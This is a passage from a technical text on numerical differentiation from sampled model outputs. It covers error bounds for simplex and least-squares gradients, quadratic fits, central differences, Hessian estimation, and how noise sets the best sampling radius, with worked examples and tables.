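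If the matrix is scaled, its condition number measures nearly the same thing as Λ. The largest singular value of Ŝ is at least 1, because its longest row has length 1, and at most √m, because it has m rows of length 1 or less. The condition number of Ŝ is therefore between Λ and √m·Λ. It is 1.7 for the spread offsets and 12.4 for the nearly collinear ones.

Without scaling, the condition number can be misleading. Conn and colleagues point out that the same set of points can have any condition number from 1 to infinity, depending on the basis chosen for the polynomial. Roberts (2025), in *Introduction to Interpolation-Based Optimization*, describes a common case in which the fit has a free intercept, so the matrix has a column of ones beside the columns of offsets. As Δ shrinks, only the offset columns approach zero, so the condition number grows even though the shape of the sample has not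 changed. Dividing the offsets by Δ removes this effect.

Values of Λ from different sources may not be comparable. Roberts defines it through Lagrange polynomials, which for a linear fit are the linear functions that equal 1 at one sample point and 0 at all the others. In the more common version, Λ is the greatest absolute value that any of these functions reaches in the ball. For a well-spread sample with steps of length Δ along each axis, that gives √n + 1, or 11 for n = 100 inputs, whereas the 2003 definition gives 1.

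The bound also depends on where it must hold. Conn and colleagues obtain 5√n·ΛLΔ/2, five times the value above, because their result covers the gradient anywhere in the ball. Marchetti and Bonvin get a smaller bound for the whole ball by adding LΔ to the bound at the centre, since the true gradient cannot change by more than LΔ over a distance Δ. Someone who wants the gradient only at the centre can use the bound there unchanged.

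### Why extra samples cannot lower the bound beyond a limit

Adding samples usually raises σ_min, but it also raises the √m in the numerator. However many samples there are, the factor √m/σ_min(Ŝ) is never below √n. The proof adds up the squares of all the entries of Ŝ in two ways:

- By rows, the sum is at most m, because each of the m rows has length at most 1.
- By singular values, the sum equals the sum of the n squared singular values, each of which is at least σ_min(Ŝ)².

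It follows that n·σ_min(Ŝ)² ≤ m, which rearranges to

√m / σ_min(Ŝ) ≥ √n

The error bound is therefore at least √n·LΔ/2 for every design. It equals this value when every offset has length Δ and all the singular values are equal, which means the sample covers all directions equally well.

Steps of length Δ along the n axes reach the limit of √n·LΔ/2 with m = n. Stepping in both directions along each axis doubles the queries to m = 2n but leaves the bound unchanged. Coope and Tappenden prove the same limit for a regular simplex sampled around its centre, which has n + 1 offsets that are not perpendicular to one another.

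In the worked example, the bound is 0.29 with the two offsets along the axes and rises to 0.72 when the diagonal offset is added. Much of the increase comes from the diagonal's greater length. But a diagonal offset of length 0.1 would still raise the bound to 0.36, because the three directions are no longer evenly spread.

Some functions reach the bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. If the model curves upwards equally in every direction, with remainder L‖s‖²/2, a forward step of length Δ along each axis overestimates each slope by LΔ/2, and the error vector has length exactly √n·LΔ/2. Pairing each forward step with a backward one cancels this error, but leaves an equally large error on a function whose remainder along each axis is (L/2)s|s|. That function curves downwards on one side of the centre and upwards on the other, so the errors from the two sides add up.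 A limit on L alone does not rule out such a function. If the curvature changes only gradually, paired steps are much more accurate, which is the basis of central differences.

Extra samples can therefore reduce the actual error on many models and help to average out noise, but they cannot bring this guarantee below √n·LΔ/2. Reducing Δ can lower the guarantee further. Conn and colleagues found the same trade-off when they considered using the differences between all pairs of sample points instead of only those from the centre. The additional equations raise the smallest singular value, but they also increase the factor in the bound that depends on the number of equations. Conn and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which bound is preferable.

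### Orthogonal and random offsets

Orthogonal offsets of equal length are the simplest way to reach the limit. They do not have to lie along the axes, because rotating a sample does not change its singular values.

Many methods draw offsets at random instead, often from a Gaussian distribution. For m offsets whose n entries are independent with spread τ = 1, a standard estimate from random matrix theory puts the smallest singular value at about √m − √n when both numbers are large and m exceeds n. A typical offset has length √n, so dividing by that length gives σ_min(Ŝ) ≈ √(m/n) − 1. The factor in the bound is then

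√m / σ_min(Ŝ) ≈ √n / (1 − √(n/m))

Compared with the best possible value, √n, this gives:

| Number of samples m | Factor relative to √n |
|---|---|
| 1.5n | 5.4 |
| 2n | 3.4 |
| 4n | 2.0 |
| 9n | 1.5 |
| 100n | 1.1 |

Random offsets thus need four queries per input to come within a factor of two of what orthogonal offsets achieve with one. These figures are slightly too favourable because Δ is the length of the longest offset. Among 400 Gaussian offsets for a model with 100 inputs, the longest has length about 12 instead of the typical 10, which raises the factor from 20 to 24, compared with 10 for orthogonal offsets. Rescaling every offset to the same length avoids this increase.

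When m = n, the estimate √m − √n of the smallest singular value is zero, while the true value is positive but only of order 1/√n. After scaling, the bound is roughly n times that of an orthogonal design with the same number of queries. A square random design is therefore a poor choice when the user can freely choose the sample points.

These comparisons are between error bounds, and the actual errors can rank differently. If the model again curves equally in every direction and has 100 inputs, the remainders at 400 Gaussian offsets are all nearly equal, and their effects largely cancel because the offsets point in random directions. If a typical offset is as long as the forward steps, the expected error is about 0.58 times that of forward differences along the axes, even though the bound is more than twice as large.

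### When the bound is close and when it is far too large

A strict error bound must hold for the worst-case function, and occasionally a very simple function comes close to that worst case. One of Marchetti and Bonvin's examples is f(x, y) = x² + 6y, with the centre point at (0, 2/3) and samples at (−1, 1/2) and (1, 1/2). Moving from the centre to either sample raises the output by 1 through x² and lowers it by 1 through y, so the output is 4 at all three points. The estimated gradient is therefore (0, 0), but the true gradient at the centre is (0, 6). The error is 6, close to the delta bound of 6.17.

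For the nearly collinear offsets in the worked example, by contrast, no function with L = 4.16 comes near the bound of 2.66. The derivation limits each remainder separately, as if neighbouring samples could have remainders of full size and opposite sign. But the remainder is itself a smooth function, and its slope at an offset s is at most L‖s‖. Between the first and third samples, which are 0.02 apart, it can change by at most

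4.16 × 0.102 × 0.02 = 0.0085

Dividing by 0.02 gives a bound of 0.42 on the error in the y-slope. A similar argument bounds the error in the x-slope by 0.24, so the Euclidean norm of the gradient error is below 0.5.

The two examples differ in where the samples lie. The nearly collinear offsets are close together on one side of the centre, so their remainders are similar and almost cancel when subtracted. In Marchetti and Bonvin's example, the samples lie on opposite sides, and their remainders combine to hide the slope in y. Truncation error may therefore be large when σ_min is small, but it need not be. Noise can differ sharply even between nearby samples, so a small σ_min can amplify it by the full factor of 1/σ_min.

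The method of proof can also loosen the bound. With samples at the centre and at ±Δ along each axis, Roberts's general theorem limits the gradient error of a fit with a free intercept to (2 + √n)LΔ anywhere in the ball, and the steps of its proof give (1 + √n)LΔ at the centre. For a fit forced through the centre point, the bound derived above gives √n·LΔ/2 at the centre. Both fits return the same gradient because the offsets sum to zero, so the smaller limit holds for both. With n = 100 inputs, the two limits at the centre are 11LΔ and 5LΔ.

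### Tighter bounds

The delta bound uses the length of the longest offset for every sample. Marchetti and Bonvin propose keeping the individual lengths, which gives what they call the square column bound:

(L/2)·√(‖s₁‖⁴ + … + ‖sₙ‖⁴) / σ_min(S)

This bound needs no further assumptions and is never larger than the delta bound. The two are equal only when all the offsets have the same length. The same reasoning works for m > n, and in the worked example it reduces the bound from 0.72 to 0.51.

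Their radial bound is simpler still: L times the radius of the sphere through the centre point and all n samples. When the offsets are orthogonal, it strictly bounds the length of the error. Otherwise, it limits only the error's component along each offset, so the total error can exceed it.

One of their tests used a quadratic function with an added exponential term, L = 5.3, and outputs at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With three points and two inputs, the estimated gradient is the same whichever point serves as the centre, but the true gradient and the strict bounds change:

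| Centre point | Actual error | Radial | Square column | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 2.84 | 4.19 | 7.73 | 10.72 |
| (1, 0) | 3.14 | 4.19 | 15.6 | 21.89 |
| (0, 1) | 4.18 | 4.19 | 22.26 | 26.7 |

The radial bound held at all three points, although none of the offset pairs was orthogonal. But it failed for x² + 6y when either outer sample was the centre. The error at those points was 6.32, while the radial bound was 6.17 and the strict bounds were 27.7 and 38.0. Marchetti and Bonvin therefore call the radial bound approximate for general samples and use it in an optimiser, where excessive caution is a serious drawback.

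The three bounds differ especially widely when the offsets have unequal lengths. Marchetti and Bonvin consider orthogonal offsets, one of length 4 and the rest of length 1. With 10 inputs, the radial bound is 2.5L, the square column bound 8.1L and the delta bound 25.3L. With 100 inputs, they are 5.4L, 9.4L and 80L. The radial bound is tight here, so the other two considerably overstate the possible error.

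A user can recover much of this loss without giving up strictness by dividing each equation by the length of its offset. When m = n, this leaves the estimate unchanged. The remainder in equation i becomes at most L‖sᵢ‖/2, and the matrix becomes N, whose rows are the unit directions. The argument used for S then gives

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ (L/2)·√(‖s₁‖² + … + ‖sₙ‖²) / σ_min(N)

For orthogonal offsets, σ_min(N) is 1 and this bound equals the radial bound. For the three centre points in the table it is 4.4, 7.3 and 21.1, each below the square column bound. The improvement is small at (0, 1) because the two offsets from there point in similar directions, and rescaling their lengths doesn't change the angle between them.

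When m > n, dividing by distance changes the fit. The formula then applies to the weighted fit, with m lengths under the square root. In the worked example, distance weighting reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.19 and the bound from 0.72 to 0.42.

The exact worst case for the gradient is harder to find. Cao, Wen and Yuan (2023), in *The Error in Multivariate Linear Extrapolation with Applications to Derivative-Free Optimization*, explain that it requires maximizing the length of the error vector over all functions with the given L. Length is a convex function, and maximizing a convex function is generally difficult. They conclude that a tight formula appears to be unobtainable, and present a bound that adds up the largest contribution from each sample. In the notation used here it is

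(L/2)·(‖c₁‖‖s₁‖² + … + ‖cₘ‖‖sₘ‖²)

where cᵢ is column i of S⁺. Cao and colleagues state it for n + 1 interpolation points, but the identity g − ∇f = S⁺r extends it to larger samples. The formula allows every contribution to point in the same direction, which can be too pessimistic. For forward differences it gives n·LΔ/2 instead of √n·LΔ/2, ten times too much with 100 inputs.

With few samples, direct calculation does better. Set each remainder to its positive or negative limit, ±L‖sᵢ‖²/2, compute S⁺r for every combination of signs, and take the longest result. This is a valid bound because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Reversing all the signs does not change the length, so 20 samples require about 524,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. For the two sets of offsets in the worked example, the results are:

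| | Spread offsets | Nearly collinear offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Worst combination of signs | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| Sum of contributions | 0.51 | 2.21 |
| Square column | 0.51 | 2.60 |
| Delta | 0.72 | 2.66 |

Trying the possible signs of the remainders halves the delta bound for the spread offsets, but it helps much less for the nearly collinear ones because it still allows neighbouring remainders to have opposite signs.

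More is known about a related quantity, the error in an output that the fitted linear function predicts at a new point. With one input and samples at 0 and Δ, the greatest possible error at t is

(L/2)·|t(t − Δ)|

This limit is LΔ²/8 halfway between the samples but LΔ² at 2Δ, so the error can be eight times larger outside the sampled interval than at its middle. With several inputs, approximation theorists already knew the exact limit for points inside the simplex. Cao and colleagues extended this to points outside it, where optimisers usually search for their next step. They show how to compute the exact limit numerically and derive formulas that are exact under stated conditions, including formulas for every arrangement of samples with two inputs.

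One of their applications concerns an optimiser that repeatedly reflects the worst corner of a regular simplex through the opposite face. If each corner is a distance Δ from the simplex's centre, the linear prediction at the reflected corner is wrong by at most 2(n + 1)LΔ²/n. *Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method* (2025) later used the analysis to track how outputs change as such a simplex moves. For someone explaining a model, these limits concern how far an output predicted from the fit could be from the model's actual output after a specified change in the inputs, rather than how accurate the gradient is.

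## Adding curvature: quadratic fits and central differences

Curvature caused the error of (0.2, 0.1) in the worked example's linear fit. One remedy is to estimate the curvature together with the gradient, and another is to place the samples in opposite pairs so that the effect of the curvature cancels. With either remedy, the truncation error shrinks in proportion to Δ² instead of Δ, provided the curvature changes gradually.

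### Estimating the gradient and Hessian together

For two inputs and an offset (a, b), Taylor's theorem gives the change in output as

a·f_x + b·f_y + ½a²·f_xx + ab·f_xy + ½b²·f_yy + R

where the subscripts denote partial derivatives and R is the remainder. This expression is quadratic in the offset but linear in the five unknown derivatives. Least squares therefore works as before, with a design matrix whose rows are (a, b, ½a², ab, ½b²).

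With n inputs, the gradient has n entries. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has n(n+1)/2 different entries, and their number soon dominates:

| Inputs n | Gradient entries | Hessian entries | Unknowns in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 5,150 |

A full quadratic fit needs at least one query per unknown, plus one for the centre point. That makes 6, 66 and 5,151 queries.

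The positions of the samples matter as well as their number. With two inputs, the fit has no unique solution if the centre point and all the samples lie on one conic, meaning an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a pair of lines. The quadratic function that defines the conic is zero at all these points, so adding it to the fit would change the estimated derivatives without changing the fitted output at any of them. The two input axes are such a pair of lines. However many samples lie along them, estimating f_xy, the interaction between the inputs, requires at least one query that changes both inputs.

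For f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y at (1, 1), where the output is 6, five offsets are enough:

| Offset | Difference from 6 | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.51 | 0.1f_x + 0.005f_xx = 0.51 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.49 | −0.1f_x + 0.005f_xx = −0.49 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.1f_y + 0.005f_yy = 0.50 |
| (0, −0.1) | −0.50 | −0.1f_y + 0.005f_yy = −0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.04 | 0.1f_x + 0.1f_y + 0.005f_xx + 0.01f_xy + 0.005f_yy = 1.04 |

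Adding the first two equations gives f_xx = 2, and subtracting them gives f_x = 5. The next two give f_yy = 0 and f_y = 5 in the same way. The last equation then reduces to 1.01 + 0.01f_xy = 1.04, so f_xy = 3. The fit recovers the true gradient (5, 5) and Hessian exactly because f is quadratic, so its second-order Taylor expansion has no remainder.

On other models the remainder at an offset s can be as large as M‖s‖³/6, where M bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Estimating a slope means dividing an output difference by a distance of order Δ, which leaves an error of order Δ². Estimating a second derivative means dividing by Δ², which leaves an error of order Δ. The Hessian estimate is therefore less accurate than the gradient estimate from the same queries.

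If the model is smooth enough, each additional polynomial degree improves the error bound by another power of Δ. In *Numerical differentiation on scattered data through multivariate polynomial interpolation*, Dell'Accio, Di Tommaso and colleagues (2021) give error bounds for derivatives of any order, using polynomials that pass through selected points of a scattered sample. But the number of coefficients rises steeply with the degree, and a full cubic in 100 inputs has 176,851.

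### Cancelling the curvature with opposite pairs

Reversing an offset reverses the sign of the gradient term but not of the curvature term, since (−s)ᵀH(−s) equals sᵀHs. Subtracting the two outputs therefore removes the Hessian, whatever its value:

½(f(x + s) − f(x − s)) = ∇f·s + ½(R(s) − R(−s))

The higher even-order terms of the Taylor series cancel too. The remaining error in each equation is at most M‖s‖³/6.

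Suppose that a sample contains k opposite pairs, and let S now hold one offset from each pair. Solving the k equations by least squares gives what *Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* calls the generalised centred simplex gradient. The derivation of the linear bound carries over with the smaller remainder:

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ √k·MΔ² / (6σ_min(Ŝ))

*Error bounds for overdetermined and underdetermined generalized centred simplex gradients* proves that the error is of order Δ² for any number of pairs, provided a full-rank condition holds. With one pair along each input axis, the estimate is the central difference, which takes 2n queries and has an error bound of √n·MΔ²/6.

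In the worked example, the pair along x gives (0.51 + 0.49)/2 = 0.50, and the pair along y gives (0.50 + 0.50)/2 = 0.50. Dividing both by 0.1 gives the exact gradient, (5, 5). This calculation uses four queries and needs neither the centre output nor an estimate of the Hessian.

Some functions reach the central-difference bound. If f is the sum of the cubes of its inputs, M is 6, and each entry of the central-difference gradient is too large by exactly Δ². The error vector then has length √n·Δ², which equals √n·MΔ²/6. The earlier bound of √n·LΔ/2 also holds for paired steps along the axes, even when M is large or infinite. The new bound is smaller whenever Δ is less than 3L/M.

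A quadratic fit and a linear fit give the same gradient if the sample contains the opposite of every offset in it. Reversing an offset flips the signs of its entries in the gradient columns but not in the curvature columns. The products of the two therefore cancel within each pair, so the gradient columns are orthogonal to the curvature columns. Including the curvature columns then doesn't change the gradient estimate and is useful only for estimating the Hessian.

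For someone who can choose the queries and wants only the gradient of a model with 100 inputs, 200 paired queries are therefore a better choice than a full quadratic fit, which needs 5,151. The quadratic fit is more useful for scattered data without opposite pairs, such as the leaf scans of Belward and colleagues.

A smaller quadratic fit helps when an input can move in only one direction. A credit model may not accept negative debt, for instance, which rules out central differences for an applicant with no debt. Two steps in the allowed direction, of lengths t and 2t, determine both the slope and the curvature along that input. Solving for the slope gives

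(4f(x + t) − f(x + 2t) − 3f(x)) / 2t

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, steps with t = 0.1 give the following estimates:

| Formula | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Forward difference | 3.31 |
| One-sided quadratic fit | 2.98 |
| Central difference | 3.01 |

The one-sided fit has twice the error of the central difference here, but far less than the forward difference. Applying it to all n inputs takes 2n + 1 queries, because the interaction terms are zero when each step changes only one input.

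### A bound for the quadratic fit on scattered samples

Belward and colleagues derive an error bound for a quadratic fit with two inputs and any number of scattered samples. They divide each equation by the length of its offset, as in their weighted linear fit. If the unit direction of an offset is (c, d), its row in the matrix A becomes

(c, d, ½‖s‖c², ‖s‖cd, ½‖s‖d²)

The right-hand side q contains the difference quotients, and u is the vector of the five true derivatives. The remainder is at most M‖s‖³/6, so dividing it by ‖s‖ leaves an error of at most M‖s‖²/6 ≤ MΔ²/6. Thus q = Au + ρ, where the vector ρ contains the m errors and has length at most √m·MΔ²/6. If the columns of A are independent, the error vector for all five derivatives has length at most ‖ρ‖/σ_min(A), as in the linear case. The gradient error consists of two of that vector's entries, so the same bound applies to it.

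The result is

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ √m·MΔ² / (6σ_min(A))

Belward and colleagues write the bound as λ√m·h²/(6σ_min), with λ for M and h for Δ, and divide both sides by ‖∇f‖ to get a relative error. They point out that the Δ² in the numerator does not guarantee second-order accuracy, because σ_min(A) can also depend on the radius.

They tested the bound on sin(r)/r, where r is the distance from the origin, at the point (3, 4). They generated 100 random offsets with lengths between 1 and 2, kept the 30 shortest and shrank this ring of samples to five different sizes. Since they knew the formula, they could calculate a value for M from its third derivatives. The relative errors and bounds were:

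| Inner radius of the ring | Gradient error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 × 10⁻² | 8.88 |
| 0.025 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.888 |
| 0.0025 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.88 × 10⁻² |
| 0.00025 | 1.33 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.88 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.000025 | 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.88 × 10⁻⁴ |

At the largest radius, the fit returned (0.0565, 0.0750), while the true gradient is (0.0571, 0.0761). Each tenfold reduction in radius cut the error by a factor of 100 but the bound by only a factor of 10, so the bound became looser relative to the error as the estimate improved.

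### Why the bound has the wrong order

The first two columns of A contain unit directions, which stay the same when the sample shrinks. The three curvature columns contain the factor ‖s‖, so they shrink with the sample. In the test, two of the five singular values therefore stayed almost constant, while the other three fell tenfold each time the radius did. Because σ_min(A) is one of those three, the ratio Δ²/σ_min(A) decreases only in proportion to Δ.

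At a small radius, curvature hardly affects the outputs, so the combination of unknowns that the data barely determine consists almost entirely of second derivatives. The derivation still divides all of ρ by σ_min(A), which treats the gradient as equally hard to determine. The resulting bound has the right order for the Hessian, whose error in the test fell roughly in proportion to the radius, from 2.2 × 10⁻² to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

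Belward and colleagues also built up the least-squares solution one singular value at a time, starting with the largest. At radius 0.0025, the terms for the two large singular values gave a gradient of (0.0571, 0.0761), which agrees with the final estimate to three significant figures. Nearly all of the Hessian came from the terms for the three small singular values, which raised the second derivatives from below 0.00002 to their final values of 0.068, 0.065 and 0.105.

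The printed singular values appear to be divided by the number of samples, 30. Each of the 30 rows of A begins with a unit vector, so the squares of the singular values must sum to at least 30, but the squares of the printed values sum to about 0.03. Multiplying the two large values by 30 makes their squares sum to 30. This constant factor does not change the trend with radius, but it makes the absolute size of the bounds uncertain, and therefore also the exact gap between bound and error.

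### Eliminating the curvature columns first

To get a bound of the right order, we must separate the gradient from the Hessian before dividing by a singular value. A QR factorisation of the three curvature columns gives a rotation that leaves the second derivatives in only three of the m equations. The remaining m − 3 equations, whose matrix we call B, involve only the gradient. For any gradient, some choice of second derivatives satisfies the other three equations exactly, so solving with B gives the same gradient as the full fit. Belward, Turner and Ilić (2008) had already used this elimination in *On derivative estimation and the solution of least squares problems*. It grew out of work on the diffusion equation.

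The rotation does not change the length of ρ, and dropping three of its entries cannot lengthen it. Therefore

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ √m·MΔ² / (6σ_min(B))

Moving all the samples towards the centre in the same proportion multiplies the curvature columns by a common factor. The columns still span the same space, so B does not change. The bound is now proportional to Δ², as the observed error is. Belward and colleagues list singular values of B that agree to five digits at all five radii. Their modified bound fell by a factor of 100 at each step, from 0.983 at the largest radius to 9.83 × 10⁻⁹ at the smallest.

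In 2009 they offered this correction as a conjecture based on the experiment. They said a rigorous treatment would follow in *Error Bounds for Least Squares Gradient Estimates* (Turner, Belward and Oqielat), which appeared in 2010.

The conjecture replaces σ_min(A) with the smaller of the two large singular values of A, but its justification uses the singular values of B. The two sets of values matched closely in the test, but they can differ when the samples lie on one side of the centre. For example, with one input and samples at 0.1 and 0.2, the only singular value of B is 1/√5, or about 0.45, while the large singular value of A approaches √2, or about 1.41, as the sample shrinks. The proof above supports only the value from B.

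A simpler precaution, which works for any number of inputs and needs no elimination, is to divide the curvature columns by Δ and treat Δ times each second derivative as the unknown. The smallest singular value of the rescaled matrix depends only on the shape of the sample, and using it in place of σ_min(A) also gives a gradient bound of order Δ². This bound is never smaller than the one from B, but dividing it by Δ also gives a bound on the Hessian error. A smallest singular value close to zero after rescaling means the samples are badly placed for a quadratic fit, whereas without rescaling it may be small only because Δ is small.

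### Estimating interactions between inputs

A user can also estimate the Hessian by comparing gradients at different points. Hare, Jarry–Bolduc and Planiden (2020), in *Hessian approximations*, compute a simplex gradient at the centre point and at several points around it, then apply the pseudoinverse again to the differences between these gradients. They call the result the nested-set Hessian.

In the worked example, forward steps of 0.1 from three starting points give:

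| Starting point | Simplex gradient | Change from (1, 1), divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5.1, 5.0) | |
| (1.1, 1) | (5.3, 5.3) | (2, 3) |
| (1, 1.1) | (5.4, 5.0) | (3, 0) |

The last column contains the rows of the true Hessian. All three gradients have the same error, (0.1, 0), so subtracting one from another cancels it. If the function is not quadratic, the errors cancel only approximately.

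The three gradients share several sample points, so the calculation takes six queries. Hare and colleagues prove that the offsets can always be chosen to share points this way, which brings the total to (n+1)(n+2)/2, the minimum for a full quadratic fit. The same outputs also determine a quadratic through all the points, and its gradient at the centre has an error of order Δ². In the example, using this gradient changes the x-slope from 5.1 to 5 without another query.

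For steps of length t along the axes, the bound on the Hessian error is (5/3)n√n·Mt. With 100 inputs, that is about 1,667Mt, compared with 1.67Mt² for the central-difference gradient. These are worst-case limits, but they show how much harder the Hessian is to estimate accurately when there are many inputs. The method also allows one step length within each gradient and another between the starting points. The general bound contains the ratio of the larger to the smaller, so reducing only one does not make the bound approach zero.

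For steps sᵢ and sⱼ along the axes of two inputs, the estimate of their interaction comes from the mixed difference

f(x + sᵢ + sⱼ) − f(x + sᵢ) − f(x + sⱼ) + f(x)

The mixed difference is the effect of changing both inputs together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example it is 1.04 − 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.03, and dividing by 0.1 × 0.1 gives the interaction entry of 3. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every mixed difference is zero, however curved those functions are.

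Few questions about a model require the entire Hessian. Four queries are enough to estimate the interaction between two chosen inputs. To find how one input interacts with all the others, a user can compute two simplex gradients, one at the centre and one a step away along that input. If the gradients share points, this takes 2n + 1 queries, or 201 for a model with 100 inputs.

Interactions depend more heavily than gradients on which output the user differentiates. The gradients of the probability p and the log-odds z always agree in sign, but their interactions may not. Differentiating p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) twice gives

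p_uv = p(1 − p)·(z_uv + (1 − 2p)·z_u·z_v)

In the credit example z_uv is 0.004. For the applicant with p of about 0.40, the bracket is 0.004 − 0.0025, so the interaction is positive for both the log-odds and the probability. If the model's constant term were lower, so that the same applicant had a probability of 0.1, the derivatives of z would not change, but the bracket would become 0.004 − 0.0101, which is negative. Extra debt would then increase the effect of income on the log-odds but reduce its effect on the probability. An analyst who reports that two inputs reinforce each other therefore has to say which output this applies to.

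## Noise, rounding and the choice of sampling radius

The truncation bounds shrink with the radius Δ, which suggests sampling as close to the centre point as possible when the outputs are exact. But real outputs contain errors, from rounding for example, that do not shrink with the radius. As the samples move closer together, the true differences between their outputs get smaller, so the errors make up more of the differences the user observes.

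### How least squares amplifies noise

Let f be the smooth function to differentiate, and suppose that a query at a point y returns f(y) + η(y). The error η(y) is at most the noise level ε in absolute value. Each output difference contains two such errors, one from the sample and one from the centre point:

eᵢ = η(x + sᵢ) − η(x)

Its size is therefore at most 2ε. Stacking these errors as a vector e gives d = S∇f + r + e. If the offsets cover every direction, multiplying by the pseudoinverse gives

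g − ∇f = S⁺r + S⁺e

The term S⁺r is the truncation error from before. The vector e has length at most 2√m·ε, so the same argument as for r gives

‖S⁺e‖ ≤ 2√m·ε / σ_min(S) = 2√m·ε / (Δ·σ_min(Ŝ))

Halving every offset doubles this bound, while it halves the bound on the truncation error. Together they give

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ (√m / σ_min(Ŝ)) · (LΔ/2 + 2ε/Δ)

Berahas and colleagues prove this for m = n. The shape factor √m/σ_min(Ŝ) multiplies both kinds of error, and Δ appears only in the bracket, so a user can choose the shape and the radius separately.

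### The best radius for forward differences

With forward differences the shape factor is √n, and the bound becomes

√n·LΔ/2 + 2√n·ε/Δ

Setting its derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives the best radius:

Δ = 2√(ε/L)

The two terms are then equal, and the bound is 2√(nLε). For a model with n = 10, L = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the best radius is 0.01:

| Radius Δ | Truncation term | Noise term | Total |
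|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.632 | 0.64 |
| 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.64 |

A radius twice too large or twice too small raises the error bound by only 25%, but one ten times too large or too small makes the bound five times larger. The best radius Δ is proportional to the square root of ε/L, so a user who misjudges ε by a factor of four will still choose a radius within a factor of two of the best one.

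The minimum also limits which gradients the method can measure. To guarantee a relative error of at most θ, Berahas and colleagues require the gradient to have length at least 2√(nLε)/θ. In the example, guaranteeing an error of at most 25% requires a gradient of length at least 0.51. Where the model is flatter, no radius gives that guarantee, and the user needs less noise or a better formula.

### Central differences and larger steps

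Central differences divide the difference between two outputs by 2Δ, which halves the noise term. If the Hessian is M-Lipschitz, the bound is

√n·MΔ²/6 + √n·ε/Δ

The error bound is smallest at Δ = (3ε/M)^(1/3), where the noise term is twice the truncation term and the bound equals √n·(9Mε²)^(1/3)/2. The summary table of Berahas and colleagues instead lists (6ε/M)^(1/3), the radius that makes the two terms equal, where the bound is only about 6% higher.

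If the model in the example also has M = 4, the best radius for central differences is 0.042 and the error bound is 0.011. Central differences therefore cut the bound by a factor of eleven with twice as many queries. Most of the gain comes from the larger radius, which is possible because the curvature cancels.

A radius that is too large now increases the error bound more than one that is too small by the same factor. Kostyrka (2024), in *Fast and accurate parallel numerical derivatives in R*, notes that the total error of a central difference grows with the square of the step above the optimum, but only in inverse proportion to the step below it. By the formula above, a radius ten times too large multiplies the bound by 33, and one ten times too small multiplies it by 6.7, so a smaller radius is safer when the optimum is uncertain.

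Formulas with more points cancel further Taylor terms and allow still larger steps. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) tabulates the best step and the resulting error for many of them. One example uses steps of Δ and 2Δ in both directions along each input:

(8(f(x + Δ) − f(x − Δ)) − (f(x + 2Δ) − f(x − 2Δ))) / 12Δ

Its noise term is 1.5ε/Δ per input, half as large again as for the central difference. But if the model is smooth enough, its truncation error is proportional to Δ⁴, so the total error falls faster as the noise decreases:

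| Formula | Queries | Best step is proportional to | Smallest bound is proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward difference | n + 1 | ε^(1/2) | ε^(1/2) |
| Central difference | 2n | ε^(1/3) | ε^(2/3) |
| Four points per input | 4n | ε^(1/5) | ε^(4/5) |

For a function computed in double precision, with relative rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, Kostyrka gives a rule-of-thumb step of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for central differences. This step gives 10 or 11 correct digits when the function and its third derivative are of similar size. According to Kostyrka, at least half the digits of a forward difference and at least a third of the digits of a central difference are wrong.

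Second derivatives need larger steps than first derivatives because their formulas divide by Δ², so a single radius rarely suits both the gradient and the Hessian. The mixed difference that estimates an interaction contains four outputs, so noise can change the estimate by up to 4ε/Δ². In f(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y, the interaction is 3. With ε = 0.0001 and steps of 0.01, noise could shift the estimate by 4, more than the interaction, whereas steps of 0.1 reduce the possible shift to 0.04. Kostyrka's double-precision step for second derivatives is 0.00027, about 45 times the step for first derivatives.

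### The exact worst case for bounded noise

The bound 2√m·ε/σ_min(S) can overstate the effect of noise. For m = n, Marchetti and Bonvin give the exact worst case, which they call the l-min bound. They split the n + 1 points, including the centre, into two groups and measure the distance between the parallel flat spaces that contain them. If l_min is the smallest such distance over all possible splits, then

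‖S⁺e‖ ≤ 2ε / l_min

The worst-case noise adds ε to every output in one group and subtracts ε from every output in the other. With two inputs, the three points form a triangle, and l_min is its smallest height.

The nearly collinear offsets (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.02) form a thin triangle with the centre point, and its smallest height is 0.0196. The l-min bound, which uses this height, is 102ε, while the singular-value bound is 201ε. Noise of −ε at the first sample and +ε at the second sample and the centre produces an error equal to the l-min bound. For forward differences the two bounds are equal, and with steps of 0.1 they are 28ε, just over a quarter of the error from the thin triangle.

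For m > n, a user can find the exact worst case by computing S⁺e for every combination of +ε and −ε errors in the m + 1 outputs and taking the longest vector. As with the remainders, the maximum occurs at a corner of the box of possible errors.

### Random noise and averaging

Extra samples do not lower the worst-case bound on the gradient error caused by noise below 2√n·ε/Δ, because √m/σ_min(Ŝ) is never less than √n. Repeating a query averages out independent random errors with mean zero, but not errors that are the same each time, such as rounding.

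Suppose each output has an independent error with standard deviation ν. The covariance matrix of the estimate, whose diagonal contains the variances of the gradient entries, is

ν²((SᵀS)⁻¹ + uuᵀ), where u = S⁺1

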